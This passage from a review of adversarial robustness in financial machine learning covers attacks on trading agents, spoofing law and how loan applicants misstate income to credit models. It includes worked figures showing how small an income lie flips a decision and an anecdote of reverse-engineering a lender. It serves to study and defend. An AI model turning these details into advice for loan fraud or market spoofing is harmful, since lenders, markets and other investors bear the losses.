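In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) used a simulated market that responds to trades. Their attacker can influence the victim only by trading. It cut profits by an average of 88%, 74% and 67% for three kinds of victim. Direct trades with the attacker accounted for only 10–18% of the losses. The rest apparently came from changes in the order book that led the victim into bad trades with others.

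The attacker lost 17%, 26% and 40% of its starting capital, which the paper describes as cheap, while the victim's losses are given as percentages of its profit. Both started with the same amount of capital. If the best-defended victim would have earned 1% on its capital that day, losing 67% of that profit would cost it 0.67% of its capital, while the attacker would lose 40%, about sixty times as much. Such an attack makes sense only for someone with a much larger gain elsewhere. The attacker also trained with access to the probabilities behind the victim's decisions, which an exchange doesn't publish.

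In the simulated market of *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), fake orders were profitable. Ten traders who used the order book to predict prices lost money, while the thousand who ignored it did slightly better, presumably because the ten could no longer exploit them. Smaller fake orders drew less response and earned less, so an attack small enough to avoid notice may be too small to make money. In a real market, traders who kept losing could stop relying on the order book.

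Simulators differ in how much market reaction they include. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) describes an earlier market-making simulation in which trades did not directly affect the price. The newer version lets each trade move the price and orders arrive in clusters, as they do in real markets.

Reactions can also make an attack worse. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010 and found that adding 400 language-model agents that sell when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%, even without an attacker. Loss limits enforced outside the language model removed the effect. The study also bears on whether an attacker can guess the victim's model, because builders copy a few published designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub. A small investor's agent may therefore be easy to imitate. Professional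 firms keep their models and data secret, and *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists this among the obstacles to reproducing results.

### Spoofing law

Spoofing is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone fills them. The United States explicitly banned it in futures and other commodity contracts in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, while authorities pursue fake orders in shares such as Ford under the rules against market manipulation. FINRA, which regulates American brokerages, fined nine traders at Trillium Brokerage Services for spoofing in 2010, according to *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024). The same paper cites a definition from the European regulator ESMA that closely matches the worked example. It describes someone placing many orders on one side of the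 book, often away from the best prices, while intending to trade on the other side.

The $100,000 capital limit doesn't account for legal penalties. In the worked example, a 36% success rate and a 3% fill risk give an expected profit of $12 per attempt. One fine of $120,000 in every 10,000 attempts would reduce that profit to zero. Tampering with a price feed avoids the spoofing rules but would normally involve hacking or fraud.

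Goldblum and colleagues suggest that optimised orders may be harder to detect than handmade ones, and an alarm set for unusually large orders could well miss orders amounting to 0.4% of the book. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and a program written to mislead other traders' models and then cancel its orders would be strong evidence of it. A universal perturbation also repeats the same sequence of orders, and an exchange could look for that sequence because it knows which account placed and cancelled each order.

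The legal risk is lower on cryptocurrency exchanges, which Fabre and Challet describe as lacking market surveillance and strong regulation. They used a neural network to predict how each new order on Coinbase would move the prices of Bitcoin and Ether over the next second, and calculated what a spoofer could expect to gain. By that measure, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. The calculation can't show how many of the traders who placed them meant to cancel.

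## From test sets to working lenders: verification, actual misreporting and supervision

Robustness studies begin with a complete loan record and end with a prediction. At a working lender, the applicant supplies only part of the record, staff or software may check that part, and the prediction has no effect until the lender compares it with a cut-off. The table shows the steps in a typical personal loan application.

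| Step | What the applicant knows | What the applicant can change | Test assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | The questions and their own finances | Income, employment, loan amount, purpose | Every mutable field can move by the same ε |
| Credit report | Roughly what their own report contains | Balances, by paying them down | Card balances and credit use are self-reported |
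| Income check | Which documents the lender requests, if any | Payslips and bank statements, by forging them | The altered figure always reaches the model |
| Score | At most an interest rate | Nothing directly | The attacker sees gradients or probabilities |
| Cut-off | Approval or refusal | The next application | A fall in ROC AUC measures how many decisions change |
| Manual review | That someone may ask questions | Explanations and supporting papers | The model's output is the final decision |
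| Repayment or default | Their plans, but not future misfortunes | Whether they keep paying, if they can | The attacker knows which loans will default |

### One application from form to default

The applicant from the worked example earns $43,384 a year and pays $1,279 a month on debts. The model predicts a 20.6% chance of default, just above the lender's 20% cut-off. The applicant can't calculate gradients but can guess that a higher income will help. FGSM gets little more than that from the gradient, since it uses only the signs. But the applicant can't tell how large a lie would bring the prediction below the cut-off.

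The lender takes the debts from a credit bureau and divides them by the stated income. If the applicant claims $46,466, the most that ε = 0.05 allows, the debt ratio falls to 33.04 and the predicted risk to 18.7%. PGD lowered the risk only to 19.5% with the same income, because the box limits the debt ratio separately. The lie moves the debt ratio by 0.13 standard deviations, more than twice the budget, so the box excludes a change that an ordinary false statement causes automatically. For this applicant, claiming about $44,300 would be enough, and so would rounding up to $45,000.

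The lender's income check determines whether a false income figure reaches the model. Bank Innovation, a trade publication, analysed Lending Club's loans from the first nine months of 2015. The platform had done no income verification for about 29% of them, had verified only the source of the income for 43%, and had verified the income itself for 28%. Business Insider cited a Bloomberg report that Prosper didn't verify income or employment on about a quarter of its loans, and that neither platform necessarily rejected an application that overstated income. An applicant risks little by overstating income if the lender only replaces the false figure with the true one.

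Renaud Laplanche, then Lending Club's chief executive, said the platform skipped verification only for its very best borrowers, according to Future Nexus, an industry blog. Among loans at least a year old, the loss rate was 2.7% without verification and 2.8% with it. These rates don't show that checks are unnecessary, because the unverified borrowers were supposed to be safer from the start. But if Laplanche's account is right, applicants near the cut-off, for whom a small lie matters most, faced more checks than average. Lenders may also create a loophole if they decide whom to check using a score that includes stated income, because a large enough lie both lowers the predicted risk and avoids the check.

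These practices also affect the test data, since several robustness studies use Lending Club loans from the same years. The "clean" records in those studies contain incomes as borrowers stated them, including any lies that nobody caught, so an attack at ε = 0.05 may alter an income that was already false.

Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that an employee reviewing the file could become suspicious of an income that doesn't fit the applicant's employment or declared expenses. But $45,000 is plausible for almost anyone who earns $43,384. Some cases also get no human review, such as the overdrafts that the Luxembourg bank's model approved.

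A lender learns only months or years later whether a loan was a mistake, and only for applicants it approved. The public Lending Club files have the same gap, because they give full details only for loans that the platform issued. The tests therefore leave out the applicants it refused, whose rejections an attacker would most want to reverse.

### How many applicants are near the cut-off

A small change can reverse a decision only for someone already close to the cut-off. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, and the sums inside the logistic function follow a bell curve with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the typical applicant has an 18% risk of default. Suppose also that every applicant manipulates their file and lowers the sum by 0.07, as the attack did at ε = 0.05 in the worked example. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic would work with a lender's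 real scores.

| Cut-off | Refusals without an attack | Refusals that become approvals | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 80,800 | 2,480 | 3% |
| 20% risk | 44,400 | 3,430 | 8% |
| 50% risk | 3,040 | 550 | 18% |

The model, the applicants and the attack are the same in each row, yet the attack success rate among refused applicants ranges from 3% to 18%. The attack changes the most decisions at the 20% cut-off, where applicants are most concentrated, but its success rate is highest at 50%, where the lender refuses few people and most of them are borderline. The spread of the scores also matters. If the standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the attack would change about 6,500 decisions at the 20% cut-off. A model that separates borrowers poorly tends to bunch their scores together, so small lies change more of its decisions.

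Wrong decisions also cost the lender least in borderline cases. If a repaid $12,000 loan earns $1,800 and a default loses $7,200, the lender breaks even at a 20% risk of default. The 3,430 applicants who get past the 20% cut-off have true risks between 20% and 21.1%, and the lender loses an average of about $51 on each, or roughly $177,000 on $41 million of extra lending. If the attack lowers the sum by 0.14 instead of 0.07, it changes about twice as many decisions and the average loss also doubles, so the total rises about fourfold, to roughly $710,000. For small attacks, the lender's loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the budget.

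That calculation assumes that people who misstate their finances default as often as honest applicants with the same true finances. If the 3,430 defaulted 25% of the time, the average loss would be $450, almost nine times as much. Some evidence suggests that they do default more. *Alternative Facts in Peer-to-Peer Loans* (2019) examines loans for repaying card debt, using an index of three signs of inaccuracy: a loan amount that doesn't match the card balance, a round income and a round loan amount. Borrowers with higher scores were more likely to default, and the interest they paid didn't make up for the added risk. A high score doesn't prove that a borrower lied, since some people do earn exactly $45,000, but a lender could use such signs to decide whose income to check.

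### What mortgage records show about false incomes

Mian and Sufi's *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion* is the best-known study of misstated income. It uses government records to compare the growth in income on home-purchase applications in each American postcode from 2002 to 2005 with the growth in average income recorded by the tax authority. The excess growth on applications was largest in postcodes with low incomes and low credit scores, where mortgage lending was also growing fastest.

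Richer people moving into a poor area could produce the same gap without any fraud. Mian and Sufi reject that explanation because the credit scores of people moving into these areas fell, according to Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply*. Later events also fit the fraud explanation. The Chicago Booth business school reports that neighbourhoods with large overstatements went on to have high default rates and low or negative income growth. In Englewood and Garfield Park, two poor Chicago neighbourhoods, mortgage credit grew by an average of 55% over the three years, compared with 27% in the rest of the city, although tax data showed no economic improvement.

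This method finds areas with inflated incomes but doesn't measure how much any individual lied. A gap of 10 percentage points could mean that every applicant exaggerated by 10%, or that one in ten claimed double their income. For applicants earning $64,000, the first case is a lie of $6,400, close to FraudBench's budget of $6,164, and the second is a lie of $64,000. Robustness testing requires distinguishing these cases, which can't be done from a postcode average.

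Current figures are estimates of how many applications look suspicious. Cotality's *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026), from a company that sells fraud-detection software, estimates that 1 in 119 American mortgage applications showed signs of fraud in the second quarter of 2026. The rate was 1 in 44 for investment properties and 1 in 27 for buildings with several homes. HousingWire reported overall rates from Cotality's earlier releases of 1 in 118 for the last quarter of 2025 and 1 in 129 for the first quarter of 2026.

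Most of that movement probably comes from a change in the kinds of loans people applied for. Home purchases rose from 59% to 72% of applications between the first and second quarters, while the share for refinancing fell. Cotality explains that some government refinancing programmes don't require proof of income or assets, so they offer fewer opportunities for fraud. Applicants have no reason to falsify a field that the lender doesn't use, and deleting the mutable fields from a fraud detector works on the same principle.

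The rate of 1 in 119 comes from a predictive model that looks for suspicious patterns, not from a count of proven frauds. It covers false identities, hidden debts and false claims about living in the property as well as false incomes. Such a model can flag honest people and is likely to miss an applicant who reports an income of $43,384 as $45,000. Small misstatements, the kind that a small ε represents, could therefore be much more common than these figures suggest.

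Requiring documents makes lying harder but does not prevent it. *Mortgage fraud*, by the law firm MinterEllison, describes Australian cases involving AI-generated documents and dishonest brokers, with total losses that may reach hundreds of millions of dollars. In April 2026, officials at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from US lenders, described fraud as rare but increasingly sophisticated, according to Inside Mortgage Finance.

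### Are real lies larger than the test budgets?

None of this evidence gives the size of individual lies, so it doesn't show whether real misstatements are smaller or larger than the budgets in the tests. That probably depends on the kind of lie. Rounding an income up to the next $5,000 adds less than $5,000, which is within FraudBench's budget and often within the $3,082 that ε = 0.05 allows. Doubling a median income adds $64,000, far more than either budget allows. The Twente group's budget of a tenth of the income range would cover that lie only if the highest income left in its data was at least $640,000.

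A test at ε = 0.05 is therefore a reasonable way to study casual exaggeration, but it does not cover forged payslips. If the applicant in the worked example claimed twice the income with the same debts, the predicted risk would fall from 20.6% to 7.6%.

Lenders could measure misreporting by comparing stated incomes with verified ones. The differences across thousands of applications would show what perturbation budget is realistic. Lenders would need to verify a random sample, because checking only suspicious applicants would make misreporting look larger and more common than it is. Even then, applicants whose forged documents passed verification would be counted as honest.

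### Paying people to change their behaviour

Some lenders in developing countries judge applicants by their phone use. In Kenya, 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender when Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how people respond to a scoring rule. They also recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day. This was a black-box attack with few queries, using accounts that were cheap to replace.

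For their experiment, they recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. In some weeks the app paid participants regardless of what they did, and in others it paid them for a particular behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 cents) for every call received. They used these payments to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. The number of texts sent, for example, was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

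They model the effort of changing a behaviour by an amount d as ½cd², where c is the measured difficulty. If the rule pays β for each unit of change, a person gains most by choosing

d = β / c.

In one rule, each text sent reduced the payment by 0.395 cents, and c was 0.035. The formula predicts about 11 fewer texts, which would earn 4.5 cents for 2.2 cents' worth of effort. Unlike ε, this limit depends on the reward as well as the difficulty, and doubling the reward doubles the predicted change.

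In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants saw the exact rule, while others saw only the goal. When the rule was hidden, only 38.5% of the estimated changes across all the goals were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was visible. Hiding a model therefore gives more protection when the helpful direction isn't obvious. For example, most loan applicants know that a higher income is better, but few could guess whether high earners send more texts.

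Björkegren and colleagues compared a standard prediction rule with one trained to anticipate manipulation. The table gives the typical error in the payments (root mean squared error), averaged over all the goals.

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |

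Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The new rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. For the income goal alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

Simulated attackers can overstate the effect of manipulation, as the forecast in the last row shows. The model predicted that disclosure would increase the standard rule's error by 112% from $3.66, the error on unmanipulated behaviour. This was about five times the actual increase. The simulated participants always chose the change that paid best. Real ones had a week to respond, varied in their behaviour for other reasons and, as Björkegren and colleagues found, reacted less to penalties than to rewards. PGD similarly assumes that the attacker will find close to the best change available.

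The experiment involved no loans, so it can't show how many borrowers would cheat. Participants did nothing dishonest, faced no penalty and had discussed ways to change their phone use when they joined, all of which probably made manipulation more common than it would be among borrowers. But their rewards were only a few dollars a week, and a loan worth more than that would justify more effort. According to the paper's 2026 online appendix, the researchers favoured goals for which the two rules differed substantially. They warn that these goals may be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen ones.

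The appendix is also relevant to the studies of cost-bounded attackers, which mostly rely on assumed costs. A survey asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations of the income goal, a rule based on these guesses still achieved about 80% of the improvement that the measured costs made possible, but for the intelligence goal the guesses gave no improvement. Rough cost estimates can therefore be useful, but a lender can't tell in advance whether its own are good enough.

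### Rules that expect people to respond

Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) gave this problem its standard form in *Strategic Classification*. A lender announces a rule f. An applicant with true features x then reports the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is the value of the decision to the applicant and c is the cost of the change. The lender knows that applicants will do this and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after they have responded.

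Suppose a lender wants to approve people who earn at least $50,000. Approval is worth $600 to an applicant, and each $1,000 of overstatement costs $100 in effort and risk. Applicants will then exaggerate by up to $6,000, so a cut-off at $50,000 lets in everyone who earns $44,000 or more. If the lender raises the cut-off to $56,000, only people who really earn at least $50,000 can profitably reach it. The decisions are then correct again for applicants who exaggerate when it is profitable, but an honest applicant who earns $52,000 gets no loan.

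The solution also requires the cost to rise with the size of the lie. If a fake $10 payslip can show any income, every applicant can reach any cut-off, so the lender has to verify incomes or stop using them. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a good rule for some kinds of cost. According to Björkegren and colleagues' summary of the result, finding a rule even close to the best is NP-hard in general.

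Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which this fails. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. With retraining, the rule alternated between relying on an easily manipulated behaviour and avoiding it, and its error stayed above 1,000. A rule that anticipated people's responses had an error of 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 once people responded. The researchers chose settings that made manipulation very damaging, so the simulation shows that retraining can fail but not how often it does.

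### False statements and real improvements

Strategic classification, like most robustness tests, assumes that the true outcome stays fixed, so it also misjudges applicants who really improve their finances. The applicant in the worked example could get approved without changing the stated income by removing a debt with a $40 monthly payment, which would lower the debt ratio by 1.1 points and the predicted risk to just under 20%. The model would receive the same record whether the applicant paid off the debt or concealed it.

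No classifier can separate an applicant who hides debt from one who has repaid it if their records are identical, so adversarial training can't solve this problem. A model trained to ignore small changes in the debt ratio resists concealment but also rejects people who have reduced their debts. Lenders can better distinguish these applicants by using credit bureau data. When the debt ratio comes from a complete credit report, the main way to lower it is to owe less, so the model should respond when it falls.

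Paying off a debt doesn't always make a borrower safer. An applicant who borrows $2,000 from a relative to clear a card looks better on the credit report but owes as much as before. Someone who uses all their savings to pay off a debt has nothing left for an emergency. The payment makes default less likely only if it affects a cause of default, and a model trained on past loans learns correlations that may not be causal.

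*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, makes the same distinction. Its model leaves out behaviours that themselves affect the outcome, because changing them can be productive, as when an exam leads students to learn the subject. A lender could sort its mutable fields in a similar way before a robustness test. Stated income and loan purpose belong in the attack because an applicant can falsify them, while a balance that the bureau confirms mostly doesn't.

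### What supervisors require

None of the main official documents on this subject prescribes an adversarial test for credit models or sets a perturbation budget. SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011, recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a bank checks whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the output. This is close to a robustness test, but no attacker searches for the worst change.

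On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. Its section on testing mentions data from other samples and periods, alternative assumptions, and the quality and relevance of the inputs, but not sensitivity analysis or adversarial examples. A bank could include an attack in its assessment of the inputs, but the guidance contains no instruction to do so.

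The guidance isn't binding either. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, though they may act if the bank manages model risk so poorly that it leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, including the boosted trees and neural networks in the credit studies, but excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that used a generative model to read loan descriptions would have to rely on its general risk controls.

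The new guidance also asks banks to compare predictions with actual results and to watch for changes in their customers and data. These checks could reveal widespread lying, but lenders see the results only after borrowers start to default. Comparing stated incomes with verified ones would give an earlier signal.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models the same day. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

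The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article doesn't specify how large a change a model must withstand or which attack to test it with, and it calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

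The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a shared vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, last revised in March 2025. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and calls attacks that alter a model's inputs after training "evasion". A lender could use these categories to specify an attacker who can falsify income and loan purpose, sees one decision per application and knows nothing about the model's parameters. The taxonomy is voluntary, and the lender would still have to decide how large a misstatement to test.
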